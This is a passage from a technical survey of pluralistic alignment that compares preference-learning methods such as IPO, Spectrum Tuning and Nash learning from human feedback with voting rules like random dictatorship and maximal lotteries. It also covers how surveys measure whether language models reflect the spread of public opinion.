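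For a pair with winner y_w and loser y_l, the loss is

(ln[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] − ln[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] − 1/(2β))².

Each verdict sets a target change of 1/(2β) in the log-odds of the preferred answer, and conflicting verdicts partly cancel. With β = 0.1, the target change in the log-odds of coffee is 5 for a verdict favouring coffee and −5 for one favouring tea. If 60% of verdicts favour coffee and 40% favour tea, the average is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1. Starting from an even reference, this gives coffee odds of e:1, or a probability of 73%. Unanimous verdicts for coffee give a change of 5 and a probability of 99.3%, so the reference policy always keeps some influence.

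Bounding the reward does not make the policy match preferences. The change in log-odds is (q − ½)/β, where q is the share of people who prefer coffee, but matching preferences from an even reference requires a change of ln[q/(1 − q)]. Choosing β can make the two equal for one split, as β = 0.247 does for 60–40. The last column of the table shows the results of using this value for other splits.

| Preference split | IPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.247 |
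|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 52.5% | 51.0% |
| 60–40 | 73.1% | 60.0% |
| 90–10 | 98.2% | 83.5% |
| 100–0 | 99.3% | 88.4% |

A β near one quarter works well when opinion is close to even, because ln[q/(1 − q)] is then approximately 4(q − ½). But it splits the model's answers too evenly when opinion is lopsided. If everyone prefers coffee, the model still suggests tea 12% of the time.

#### Choosing a position before writing

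Group distributional preference optimization separates choosing a position from writing the response. The model first learns how common each belief is in a group, and then learns which responses people with each belief prefer. On the drink prompt, it would 60% of the time adopt the view that coffee is better, and then write a response that suits that view. Ordinary preference training can favour the best-written response for each belief without affecting the 60–40 split. The method needs data that link preferences to beliefs, which anonymous comparisons do not contain. Someone also has to decide which beliefs to distinguish.

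#### Many answers to the same question

If people's own answers are available, a model can learn the proportions of those answers without comparisons or rewards. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 90 tasks in which the same description has many acceptable outputs, such as survey answers, ratings, poems and draws from probability distributions. Each training example contains a description followed by a series of outputs in random order. The model learns to predict each output from the description and the outputs before it.

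The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each output. If 60% of the recorded answers are coffee, the average loss for the first answer is lowest when the model gives coffee a probability of 60%. The loss that fits a reward to people's verdicts works the same way, but this one trains the policy directly, so no later stage changes the 60%. Sorensen and colleagues make only one training pass through the data because a model that saw the same examples repeatedly could memorize individual answers.

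The tests of Spectrum Tuning used three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters and datasets kept out of training, and compared each model's probabilities with a known distribution. In 21 comparisons with the original pretrained models, Spectrum Tuning did better in 10, about equally well in 10 and worse in one. The average divergence from the known distribution was 0.069 after Spectrum Tuning, compared with 0.083 for the pretrained models and 0.228 for the developers' own instruction-tuned versions. In one test, the models had to produce random draws from an urn whose description determines the right distribution. Gemma's divergence on that test was 0.021 after Spectrum Tuning, 0.071 when pretrained and 0.185 when instruction-tuned.

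The improvement over pretraining is small compared with the damage done by instruction tuning, so much of the benefit comes from starting with a pretrained model, which already imitates the variety in its data. The choice of tasks also matters. When the researchers used the same format with a smaller set of tasks that mostly have one right answer, the divergence was 0.111, compared with 0.086 for an equally small sample of the usual tasks.

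Spectrum-tuned models also followed descriptions much better than pretrained models, putting more than 90% of their probability on valid answers, compared with about half. But they did worse than instruction-tuned models on general capabilities and often ignored precise requests, such as a request to answer in five words. Sorensen and colleagues leave open whether one model can both be an excellent assistant and sample faithfully, or developers will need separate models.

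### Why more diverse output can be less faithful

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish between covering the valid answers and giving them in the right proportions. Most of the experiments above measure only variety or coverage, even though the methods they test aim at particular distributions. The table shows how much diversity and accuracy of proportions can differ when 60% of people prefer coffee and 40% prefer tea. Entropy measures diversity. The KL divergence of people's choices from the policy measures how poorly the policy matches those choices, and it is zero when the match is perfect.

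| Policy | Entropy | Divergence from people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| 60% coffee, 40% tea | 0.673 | 0 |
| 50% coffee, 50% tea | 0.693 | 0.020 |
| 40% coffee, 60% tea | 0.673 | 0.081 |
| One third each of coffee, tea and water | 1.099 | 0.426 |
| 98.3% coffee, 1.7% tea | 0.086 | 0.966 |

The even policy is more diverse than the matching one but less faithful. Adding water as an answer raises diversity further, although nobody chose it. The reversed policy has the same entropy as the matching one but gives the minority's answer most often. The nearly one-sided policy scores low on both diversity and fidelity, so making a collapsed model more diverse will usually make it more faithful at first. Beyond 60–40, more diversity reduces fidelity.

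The right amount of diversity depends on the question. If 90% of people prefer coffee, a policy that picks coffee half the time has a divergence of 0.368, far more than the 0.020 in the table. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, note that a concentrated distribution can be appropriate when people largely agree. High entropy may reflect real disagreement among people or only a model's uncertainty.

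Fidelity also depends on whose preferences the model is meant to match. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, one group prefers option A by 80–20 and another group of equal size prefers option B by the same margin. A model that reversed the two groups' preferences would still match the overall 50–50 split, but it would be wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. A developer who wants a model to match proportions therefore has to specify the population as well as the objective.

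The next table lists the quantity each method samples in proportion to and what the method needs. Unless stated otherwise, the coffee shares assume one text per drink, an even reference policy and rewards on a log-odds scale.

| Method | Samples in proportion to | Coffee share for a 60–40 split | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability scaling | Reward of each outcome | 60% if the rewards are strengths | Non-negative rewards and a way to group texts into outcomes |
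| FlowRL | Reference × e^(r/β) | 99.8% at β = 0.067, before its adjustments for length and scale | Rewards and a reference policy |
| MARA | Equal weight above a threshold | 50% if both answers pass | Rewards, a reference policy and a threshold |
| Soft preference learning | Reference^(β/α) × e^(r/α) | 60% at α = 1 | Comparisons and a reference policy |
| Target set in advance | Reference, reweighted to fixed shares | 60% | The shares and a classifier for answers |
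| DPO with soft labels | Reference × e^(r/β) | 98.3% at β = 0.1 | An estimated split for each pair |
| IPO | Reference × e^(win rate/β) | 73.1% at β = 0.1 | Comparisons and a reference policy |
| Group distributional preference optimization | Frequency of each belief | 60% | Preferences linked to beliefs |
| Spectrum Tuning | Frequency of each recorded answer | 60% | Many people's own answers to each question |

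## Lotteries from voting theory as models for a stochastic policy

Matching a 60–40 split between two responses has a clear meaning. With three or more, people's rankings may not fit any single reward, so the developer first has to decide which distribution to aim for. Voting theorists have worked on a similar problem since the late 1960s. A probabilistic social choice rule takes everyone's ranking of the options and returns a lottery, which is a probability distribution over those options. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that training a language model on preferences has the same form. The possible responses are the options, the annotators are the voters, and the policy is the lottery.

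### Random dictatorship

Random dictatorship draws one person at random and chooses that person's favourite. Each option's probability is therefore the share of people who rank it first. If 60% of people like coffee best and 40% like tea best, the lottery gives coffee a 60% chance and tea a 40% chance.

Random dictatorship also works where preference matching had trouble. When 60% of people rank coffee above tea above water and 40% rank tea above water above coffee, matching the fitted reward makes tea the most common answer. Random dictatorship gives 60% coffee, 40% tea and no water. The number of ways to recommend a drink doesn't affect its share. If there are nine ways to recommend coffee and one way to recommend tea, the nine coffee texts together still get 60%.

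Random dictatorship is important in voting theory because of a result about honesty. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a better outcome by misreporting their preferences, and efficient if it never chooses an option that everyone likes less than some other option. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed that with three or more options, every deterministic rule with both properties lets one fixed person decide everything. Gibbard extended the analysis to rules that use chance in 1977. Brandl (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, explains that the rules with both properties are then exactly the random dictatorships. Only one of these gives every person the same chance of being drawn.

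Random dictatorship, unlike the Borda rule, is strategyproof. A person's ranking matters only if the draw picks that person, and then naming their true favourite is best.

Gibbard's theorem assumes that nobody is indifferent between two options, which is unrealistic for texts that differ by a word or two. The best-known extension that allows indifference, random serial dictatorship, puts people in a random order and lets each in turn narrow the remaining options to their favorites. Brandl notes that it is still strategyproof and never selects an option that is worse for everyone than another option. The impossibility in the paper's title concerns a stricter standard of efficiency that compares whole lotteries.

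The main drawback of random dictatorship is that it ignores everything below first place. A drink that everybody ranks a close second gets no probability. Suppose the options are espresso, latte and tea. The 60% who prefer coffee all like espresso best, and the 40% who prefer tea like latte better than espresso. The lottery then picks espresso with 60% probability and tea with 40%, and the tea drinkers' preference for latte over espresso has no effect.

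Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest that pretrained language models already resemble a random dictatorship. A model that imitates its training text expresses each view about as often as the text does, so the "voters" are the writers, weighted by how much they wrote. Spectrum Tuning, which trains a model on many people's answers to the same question, comes closer to giving each person one vote.

### Maximal lotteries

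The other rule asks which lottery would do best in a majority vote against other lotteries. Let M(y,y′) be the majority margin, which is the share of people who prefer y to y′ minus the share who prefer y′ to y. For coffee against tea, the margin is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A lottery p is maximal if, for every lottery q,

Σ p(y) q(y′) M(y,y′) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses. In words: draw one response from each lottery, ask people which they prefer, and p does at least as well as q on average.

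The 60–40 lottery fails this test. Against a policy that always suggests coffee, it ties when it draws coffee and loses by 0.2 when it draws tea, so its average margin is 0.4 × (−0.2) = −0.08. The only maximal lottery always suggests coffee.

Germain Kreweras introduced maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed them in 1984. Halpern and colleagues note that later researchers rediscovered them under other names, including the "von Neumann winner", which refers to an equivalent definition based on a game. Two players each name a drink, and the second pays the first the margin of the first player's drink over the second's. A maximal lottery is a random way of choosing a drink that never loses on average, whatever the opponent does. If both players use one, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. John von Neumann's minimax theorem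 guarantees that a maximal lottery exists. It is almost always unique and can be found efficiently by linear programming.

If some drink is a Condorcet winner, no other lottery can beat always naming it, so the maximal lottery gives it a probability of 100%. The rule randomizes only when majorities conflict. The simplest conflict is a Condorcet cycle among three equal groups with the rankings coffee–tea–water, tea–water–coffee and water–coffee–tea, where the maximal lottery gives each drink a probability of one third.

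When three drinks form a cycle, each drink's probability in the lottery is proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose the three groups make up 45%, 30% and 25% of people. Coffee beats tea by 0.4, tea beats water by 0.5 and water beats coffee by 0.1, so the lottery picks coffee with probability 50%, tea with 10% and water with 40%.

| Preferences | Maximizing the fitted reward | Random dictatorship | Maximal lottery |
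|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee or tea, 60–40 | Coffee 100% | Coffee 60%, tea 40% | Coffee 100% |
| 60% coffee–tea–water, 40% tea–water–coffee | Tea 100% | Coffee 60%, tea 40% | Coffee 100% |
| Cycle, three equal groups | Three-way tie | One third each | One third each |
| Cycle, groups of 45%, 30% and 25% | Coffee 100% | Coffee 45%, tea 30%, water 25% | Coffee 50%, tea 10%, water 40% |

In the first two rows, maximal lotteries give the 40% minority nothing, and they would give a 49% minority nothing either. In the second row, they correct the fitted reward's choice of tea but still put all the probability on one answer. Even when a maximal lottery is mixed, as in the last row, it doesn't represent groups in proportion to their size. Water is the favourite of the smallest group but gets four times as much probability as tea.

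In the unequal cycle, people can also gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose a third of the tea drinkers, 10% of the population, claim to like water best and tea second. Tea's margin over water falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and the lottery becomes 37.5% coffee, 12.5% tea and 50% water. Ranking tea lower makes the model suggest tea more often and coffee, these drinkers' least favourite, less often. Gibbard's theorem implies that some such opportunity must exist, because maximal lotteries are efficient but are not random dictatorships.

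#### What maximal lotteries do guarantee

Theorists value maximal lotteries for a combination of properties that no deterministic rule has. One is population-consistency, which requires that if two separate groups of voters would each accept a lottery, the combined group should accept it too. Maximal lotteries satisfy this because the combined group's margins are an average of the two groups' margins, and a lottery that never loses under either set of margins cannot lose under their average.

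Another property, composition-consistency, concerns near-identical options that everyone ranks next to each other, such as espresso and latte. Adding such a variant must not change the probabilities of the other options. The variants must also split their combined probability in the proportions they would get if people voted on them alone. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) prove in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* that, under mild background conditions, only maximal lotteries satisfy both properties. Random dictatorship satisfies population-consistency but not composition-consistency, since it ignores whether tea drinkers prefer espresso or latte. The original proof describes the electorate by fractions of voters, and Brandl and Brandt (2026) extend it to a finite number of voters in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*.

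Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, compared nine voting methods for ranking AI systems, treating each test as a voter. Only maximal lotteries combined population-consistency, robustness to copies and a guarantee of choosing the Condorcet winner. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also cite Brandl and Brandt's 2020 theorem that, under certain assumptions about how people compare lotteries, maximal lotteries satisfy versions of the conditions Kenneth Arrow proved incompatible for deterministic rules.

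Robustness to copies is a limited guarantee for language models because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, it covers only exact duplicates. Adding a response that is nearly equivalent to an existing one can still change the lottery, however small the difference between the two.

#### How often majorities cycle

How often maximal lotteries preserve any variety depends on how common cycles are. Brandl and colleagues cite a review of 37 empirical studies that concluded cycles are possible but probably not widespread. In one set of simulations with 15 voters, a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options and 59% of the time with 50. Even without a Condorcet winner, maximal lotteries usually concentrate on few options. In simulations with up to 30 options, they gave positive probability to fewer than four on average.

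A language model can choose among far more than 50 texts, so one text is unlikely to beat all the others. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give the example of summarizing the French Revolution, where a set of good summaries might beat every summary outside the set but not one another. A model that follows a maximal lottery could then vary the wording, or even the content, of its summaries.

That variety doesn't have to include minority opinions. Suppose the nine coffee phrasings tie with one another and each beats the tea answer 60–40. Any mixture of the nine is then a maximal lottery, even though it never produces the tea answer.

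### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues applied the same idea to language models in a method called Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF). It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the share of people who prefer the first. The preference model doesn't assume Bradley–Terry, so it can represent cycles. How often labelers saw water can change the order of fitted rewards, but it doesn't affect the preference model's estimate for coffee against tea.

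Training then looks for a policy that solves

max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers a response from π to one from π′. The margin between two policies is 2P − 1, so this objective has the same solution as the margin game. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution is the maximal lottery. Their version counts half of the people who are indifferent as preferring each response. If indifferent labelers pick at random, ordinary comparison data already do this.

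In practice, the model plays against a version of itself. Each generates a response, and the preference model's estimate serves as the reward. In Munos and colleagues' main algorithm, Nash-MD, the opponent is a mixture of the current and initial policies.

NLHF reaches coffee in the second row of the table, while RLHF reaches tea, because NLHF's opponent changes during training. Suppose the opponent is the current policy, which starts by suggesting the three drinks equally often. Tea has the best average win rate at first because it beats water unanimously. But water loses to both rivals on average and becomes rare. Once it falls below 20% of the model's answers, coffee has a higher win rate than tea and eventually takes over. A fixed reward model would keep rewarding tea for beating water even after the policy had stopped suggesting water.

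Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium reflects diverse preferences better than RLHF does. Their example has three types of people whose combined preferences form a cycle. When one type is slightly rarer than the others, RLHF always gives the same answer, but it switches to a different one if that type becomes slightly more common. The equilibrium changes smoothly with the types' shares. If the rare type's share is two percentage points below one third, the equilibrium policy gives two of the answers 34.3% of the time each and the third 31.3% of the time.

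But this smoothness depends on the cycle. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers two responses with almost equal support. In that case, both methods always give the more popular response and switch completely when the majority changes sides.

#### Adding a KL penalty

Like RLHF, NLHF usually includes a KL penalty, which applies to both players. With KL coefficient β, each response's equilibrium probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(w/β), where w is its win rate against the equilibrium policy. If a share q of people prefer coffee to tea, coffee's win rate exceeds tea's by q − ½, however often the opponent chooses each drink. The log-odds of coffee therefore rise by (q − ½)/β from their reference value.

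This is the same shift as under identity preference optimization, so with an even reference policy and β = 0.1, a 60–40 split in favor of coffee again yields a policy that picks coffee 73% of the time. As β shrinks toward zero, the policy approaches the maximal lottery and tea's probability falls to zero.

### An experiment with favourite colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma 2 2B, a small pretrained model from Google, which they prompted to name its favourite colour from a short list. They drew 2,048 comparisons from a simulated population, then trained one copy of Gemma with a reward model and PPO, and another with self-play preference optimization (SPO). SPO is an NLHF method that samples several responses from the current policy and rewards each by its average win rate against the others. They trained both copies without a KL penalty.

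| Simulated population | PPO with a reward model | SPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% blue–red–green, 40% red–green–blue | Nearly always red | Nearly always blue |
| 60% blue–red, 40% red–blue | Nearly always blue | Nearly always blue |
| Cycle, three equal groups | Always one colour, green in the run shown | About 33% each |

The first population has the same structure as the drinks example, with blue in place of coffee, red in place of tea and green in place of water. Removing green from the list changed RLHF's answer from red to blue, although nobody's ranking of red and blue had changed. SPO answered blue both times. As the theory predicts, it almost never answered red, although 40% of the population preferred it.

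The experiment is a clean but small test of the theory. It used a single prompt with one-word answers, and SPO used win rates taken directly from the dataset instead of learning a preference model that could make mistakes. The researchers also made 10% of each SPO training batch a uniform sample of the three colours and increased an entropy bonus to encourage exploration. Both changes push the policy towards an even mixture, which was the right answer for this cycle. An unequal cycle, such as 45–30–25, would have been a harder test.

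### Which games respect majorities

NLHF uses the win probability as the payoff, but a developer could use another function of it. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which the first player receives Ψ(t) when a share t of people prefers its response. NLHF is the case Ψ(t) = t. The paper assumes that no two different responses tie exactly.

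The game is Condorcet consistent if it always selects a Condorcet winner when there is one. Shi and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when

Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) for t ≥ ½, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for t < ½.

To see why this is enough, suppose coffee is the Condorcet winner. A policy that always suggests coffee guarantees a payoff of at least Ψ(½). A policy that sometimes suggests another drink gets less than Ψ(½) on average against an opponent that always suggests coffee, so it cannot be optimal.

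If there is no Condorcet winner, a weaker guarantee uses the Smith set, the smallest group of responses that each beat every response outside the group. Add prune juice to the three drinks in the cycle, and suppose a majority prefers each of the others to it. The Smith set is then coffee, tea and water. A game is Smith consistent if its solutions only ever use responses from this set. For payoffs that are continuous at ½, Shi and colleagues show that this requires

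Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½), and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for t < ½.

The equation makes the game symmetric, so one player's gain over an even result equals the other's loss. Such games also never settle on one response when there is no Condorcet winner.

Many payoffs qualify, including the log-odds ln[t/(1 − t)]. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds equal the reward gap, so this game has the same solution as reward maximization. Outside that model, its solution still follows majority preferences, while a single fitted reward may not. RLHF therefore suggests tea to a population that prefers coffee because it summarizes all the comparisons in one score per drink, not because it uses log-odds.

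These results make NLHF fairly robust to errors in the preference model. A model that estimates coffee's support at 80% instead of 60% still leads to the correct Condorcet winner, provided it also gives two identical responses even odds. But Smith consistency requires the estimates for coffee over tea and tea over coffee to add up to 100%, and Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use don't ensure this.

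The conditions also do not determine the proportions within a cycle. For the 45–30–25 cycle, Ψ(t) = t gives 50% coffee, 10% tea and 40% water. A payoff that counts only wins and losses, not their margins, gives one third to each.

### Why no such game matches preferences

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the response with the highest reward is always a Condorcet winner. Every Condorcet-consistent game therefore selects only that response, however narrow the majority. Shi and colleagues asked whether another payoff, perhaps one that violates Condorcet consistency, could produce the preference-matching policy.

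The theorem covers payoffs that use only information that comparisons provide. In the 60–40 example, comparisons show that coffee should be 1.5 times as likely as tea, but not how likely either response should be, since that depends on every other text the model could produce. So the payoff for response i against a different response j has to be f(π_i/π_j), where π is the target policy and f is a smooth function. The payoff for a response against itself is a constant C. Neither f nor C may depend on the target or on n, the number of possible responses. Under these conditions, no payoff makes every target policy the unique solution of its game.

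The proof starts from a property of unique solutions. If the target uses every response and is the only solution, it must earn the same average payoff whichever response the opponent gives:

Σ_i π_i × (payoff of i against j) = the same number for every j.

This has to hold for all targets, so it must remain true after moving a little probability from one response to another. Comparing the sums before and after the move shows that f(x) + x f′(x) must be constant. The left side is the derivative of x f(x), which means that

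f(x) = a/x + b

for some constants a and b. Substituting this into the sum gives

b + [C + (n − 1)a − b] π_j.

For the sum to be the same for every j, the expression in brackets must be zero, so b = C + (n − 1)a. But b, C and a cannot depend on n, so a must be zero. Every payoff in the game then equals C, so every policy is a solution and the target is no longer unique.

If the developer knows n, the obstacle disappears. Suppose the only responses are coffee and tea, and the target is 60% coffee and 40% tea. The first player receives 1 when both players name the same drink, −2/3 for coffee against tea, and −3/2 for tea against coffee. Naming coffee 60% of the time then has an expected payoff of zero whatever the opponent does. An opponent can exploit any higher share by naming tea and any lower share by naming coffee, so 60% is the unique solution. This could work for a survey question with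 fixed answers, but for open-ended text n is unknown and extremely large.

The theorem also doesn't cover games with regularization, which Shi and colleagues suggest may be crucial for matching preferences. A simple case supports this, in which the payoff is the log-odds and each player gets an entropy bonus with weight 1. Under Bradley–Terry, the payoff is r(y) − r(y′), so the opponent's choice only subtracts a number that the first player cannot influence. The first player therefore maximizes mean reward plus entropy, which is exactly the preference-matching objective of Xiao and colleagues. The game then has the right solution in theory, but it shares that objective's tendency to reward nonsense. It is still unknown whether a payoff that is continuous but not smooth could match preferences without regularization.

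### Estimating group sizes from comparisons

Random dictatorship would avoid these difficulties if developers knew how many people rank each response first. Kim and colleagues try to approximate it from pairwise comparisons. They call a rule population-proportional if each response's probability is at least some positive fraction α of the share of people who rank it first, with α = 1 for exact proportionality. To limit manipulation, they also require that no group smaller than the whole population can make its favourite certain by misreporting its preferences. Random dictatorship satisfies both requirements in their strongest form, while the Borda rule and maximal lotteries satisfy neither.

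Populations with different preferences can produce identical pairwise comparisons. Suppose that in one population, half the people rank coffee above tea above water and the other half rank water above tea above coffee. In a second population, half rank tea above coffee above water and the other half rank water above coffee above tea. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, but tea is nobody's favourite in the first and the favourite of half the people in the second. Pairwise data cannot distinguish the two populations, however much is collected, so no method that uses only such data can implement random dictatorship exactly.

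Comparisons do rule out many group sizes. Everyone who likes coffee best prefers it to each alternative, so their share of the population cannot exceed the smallest share that coffee wins in any comparison. Kim and colleagues describe the set of group sizes compatible with the data and choose a policy close to that set.

The simplest policy of this kind makes each response's probability proportional to its worst result. In the second row of the earlier table, coffee's worst result is 60%, tea's is 40% and water's is zero. These upper limits on the group sizes add up to 100%, so they must be the actual sizes, and the policy equals random dictatorship. The same happens in the other three rows, including both cycles. In some populations, comparisons can therefore reveal the exact share of people with each first choice, even without information about who gave which label.

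When every pair splits evenly, the limits are much less informative. With three drinks, each limit is 50%, so the policy suggests each drink a third of the time. Any one of them could be the favourite of half the population, and that half would then get two thirds of its fair share. With M responses, at least one must get a probability of 1/M or less, even though half the population might like it best. No rule based on pairwise data can therefore guarantee every group more than 2/M of its fair share, or a fifth when there are ten responses.

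Kim and colleagues also propose an adjustable version that moves gradually from proportional output towards the Condorcet winner, and they tested their approach on recommendation tasks and language models. But the number of responses is again a problem for open-ended text. Suppose there are nine coffee phrasings and one tea phrasing, people split 60–40 in favour of coffee, and opinion on the coffee phrasings is evenly divided. Each coffee phrasing does worst against another coffee phrasing, where it gets 50%, and the tea phrasing gets 40% against any coffee phrasing. If probabilities are proportional to these worst results, coffee gets a total of 4.5/4.9, or 92%, almost the same as the 93% under preference matching.

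Grouping the texts by drink before comparing them would restore 60%. Developers could instead measure first choices directly by asking people to name their favourite from the whole list or to write their own answer.

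## Distributional alignment and what aligned models do on divided questions

Opinion polls record how people answer divided questions, so researchers use them to test language models. A model is distributionally aligned with a population if it gives each answer to a question as often as people in that population do.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines this goal alongside two others. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the differences with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want no change.

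A distributionally aligned model would give these answers in 50%, 30% and 20% of conversations. Under Overton pluralism, a single response would present all three positions. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people agree with it. Under steerable pluralism, the model would adopt a viewpoint on request. If a user asked it to put people with limited mobility first, it would answer according to that priority.

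A model can meet one of these goals without meeting the others. A model that gives every user the same balanced overview is Overton-pluralistic, but its answers never vary. A distributionally aligned model may tell each user about only one position. A steerable model may still give the same answer to everyone who doesn't state a viewpoint.

The definition of each goal also leaves a decision open. Overton pluralism requires deciding which answers are reasonable, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that a bad choice creates false balance. Steering towards a broadly defined group can produce stereotypes. Distributional alignment requires choosing a target population, and for many open-ended questions nobody knows how often people would give each response.

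### How researchers measure it

Multiple-choice surveys avoid the last problem because pollsters have already counted the answers. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built the OpinionQA benchmark from 1,498 questions that the Pew Research Center had asked a panel of Americans. They gave a model each question with lettered options and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter as the next token. They then rescaled these probabilities to add up to one, leaving out the option to refuse, which they analysed separately.

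Researchers can also ask the same question many times and count the answers. This measures what users would see, including the effect of the sampling temperature, but it adds noise. If a model suggests coffee 60% of the time, coffee's share of 100 samples will typically be off by about four percentage points.

The next step is to compare the model's distribution with people's. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares, or the amount of probability that would have to move to make them equal. It treats every move alike, although survey options often have a natural order. Santurkar and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies each amount of probability by the number of steps it has to move. With N options, the distance W is at most N − 1, so they define an alignment score of

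1 − W/(N − 1),

averaged over questions. The table applies both measures to the car-free streets question.

| Model's answers | Total variation | Wasserstein | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always expand broadly | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| Always expand with exemptions | 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| Always no change | 0.80 | 1.3 | 0.35 |
| Each answer a third of the time | 0.17 | 0.3 | 0.85 |

In the first row, 30% of the probability has to move one step and 20% has to move two, which gives 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. The second model gives a less popular answer but gets the same alignment score because its answer is in the middle.

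The last model picks at random and gets the highest score, so a high score does not show that a model knows anything about the population. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) found a likely example in the World Values Survey. It ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely people's answers there matched those of OLMo-3.1-32B. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were spread nearly evenly over the options, and so were the percentages the model gave.

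### Why matching preferences differs from matching opinions

In RLHF, annotators say which response is better, not what they think about the topic. Someone who supports car-free streets may still prefer a well-written case against them to a poor case in favour.

Annotators may also prefer a response that takes no side. Suppose 60% of people support a policy and 40% oppose it, and a model can argue for it, argue against it or present both sides. If these responses have Plackett–Luce strengths of 3, 2 and 15, people prefer the argument in favour to the argument against 60% of the time, but they choose the balanced response over the argument in favour 83% of the time and over the argument against 88% of the time.

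| Response | People's opinions | Preference-matching policy |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for | 60% | 15% |
| Argues against | 40% | 10% |
| Presents both sides | 0% | 75% |

The preference-matching policy reproduces people's preferences among the responses, but its total variation distance from the distribution of their opinions is 0.75. A policy that argued for the proposal 60% of the time and against it 40% would match their opinions exactly but not their preferences. Pure reward maximization would give the balanced response every time, so a model can put all its probability on one response and still mention the minority's view.

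The result also depends on how researchers score balanced answers. If they discard those answers, the rest split 15 to 10, or 60–40, and the same model appears perfectly aligned.

It is uncertain whether annotators favour balance. Sorensen and colleagues expect RLHF to encourage Overton pluralism only to the extent that users prefer it, and they cite evidence that people like assertive answers, a preference that would discourage such pluralism. Developers can also reward balance deliberately. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes using RLHF to train a single small model to present several perspectives.

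Even if annotators always chose the response closest to their own opinion, they might not resemble the target population. If 80% of them supported the policy but only 60% of the population did, a model that matched the annotators' preferences perfectly would overstate support by 20 percentage points. Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closest to the opinions of liberal, educated and high-income Americans. The contractors in the InstructGPT project were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were over 65. The resemblance between these contractors and the groups Santurkar and colleagues identified is only suggestive, because OpenAI has not published who labelled the data for its commercial models. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) reports that alignment training creates disparities in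 how models handle opinions from different countries.

### Early comparisons before and after alignment training

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. One of them, text-davinci-003, a 2022 OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, typically gave one option a probability above 99%. When asked about approval of Joe Biden, for example, it put more than 99% on approval. On contentious topics, its answers were closer to the most common views of liberals and moderates than to the range of views within those groups.

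The reward argument predicts this kind of output when β is small, even if the majority among annotators is modest. But other results from the same study don't fit as neatly. The alignment score with political moderates was 0.792 for davinci, a pretrained model, and 0.705 for text-davinci-003. It was almost as low, at 0.716, for text-davinci-001, which OpenAI had trained with supervised methods.

Sorensen and colleagues compared several pretrained models with their aligned versions on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions. They measured the gap between the models' answers and people's answers with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions, and averaged it over five prompts. After alignment, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. On a personality questionnaire, GPT-3's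 distance fell from 0.60 to 0.44, but the researchers could not confirm that one of the two versions they tested was the aligned version of the other.

The paper groups Alpaca and Tulu, two tuned versions of the original LLaMA, with RLHF models, but both learned only from example answers. The distance from Americans' answers was 0.38 for LLaMA before tuning, 0.41 for Alpaca and 0.52 for Tulu. Supervised fine-tuning alone can therefore move a model about as far from public opinion as a full alignment process.

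Multiple-choice tests cannot detect a shift towards balanced answers unless one option gives both sides. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) looked for this shift in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* by having the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 2 7B answer 434 controversial yes-or-no questions in free text. They collected five responses per question and used GPT-4 to classify each as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The pretrained model mostly answered yes or no. The chat model gave far more "both" answers and was more consistent from one sample to the next. Its responses averaged 412 words, compared with 37 for the pretrained model.

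Lake and colleagues used a second set of open-ended questions to check what the chat model's responses left out. When a pretrained model's response contained something the chat model's responses lacked, the extra material was usually of little help to the user. They conclude that much of the apparent loss of diversity comes from removing poor answers and combining good ones. The chat model was therefore less distributionally pluralistic but more Overton-pluralistic. The study does not show that raters' taste for balance caused the change, because the chat model had also learned from example answers.

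### Results from 2025 and 2026

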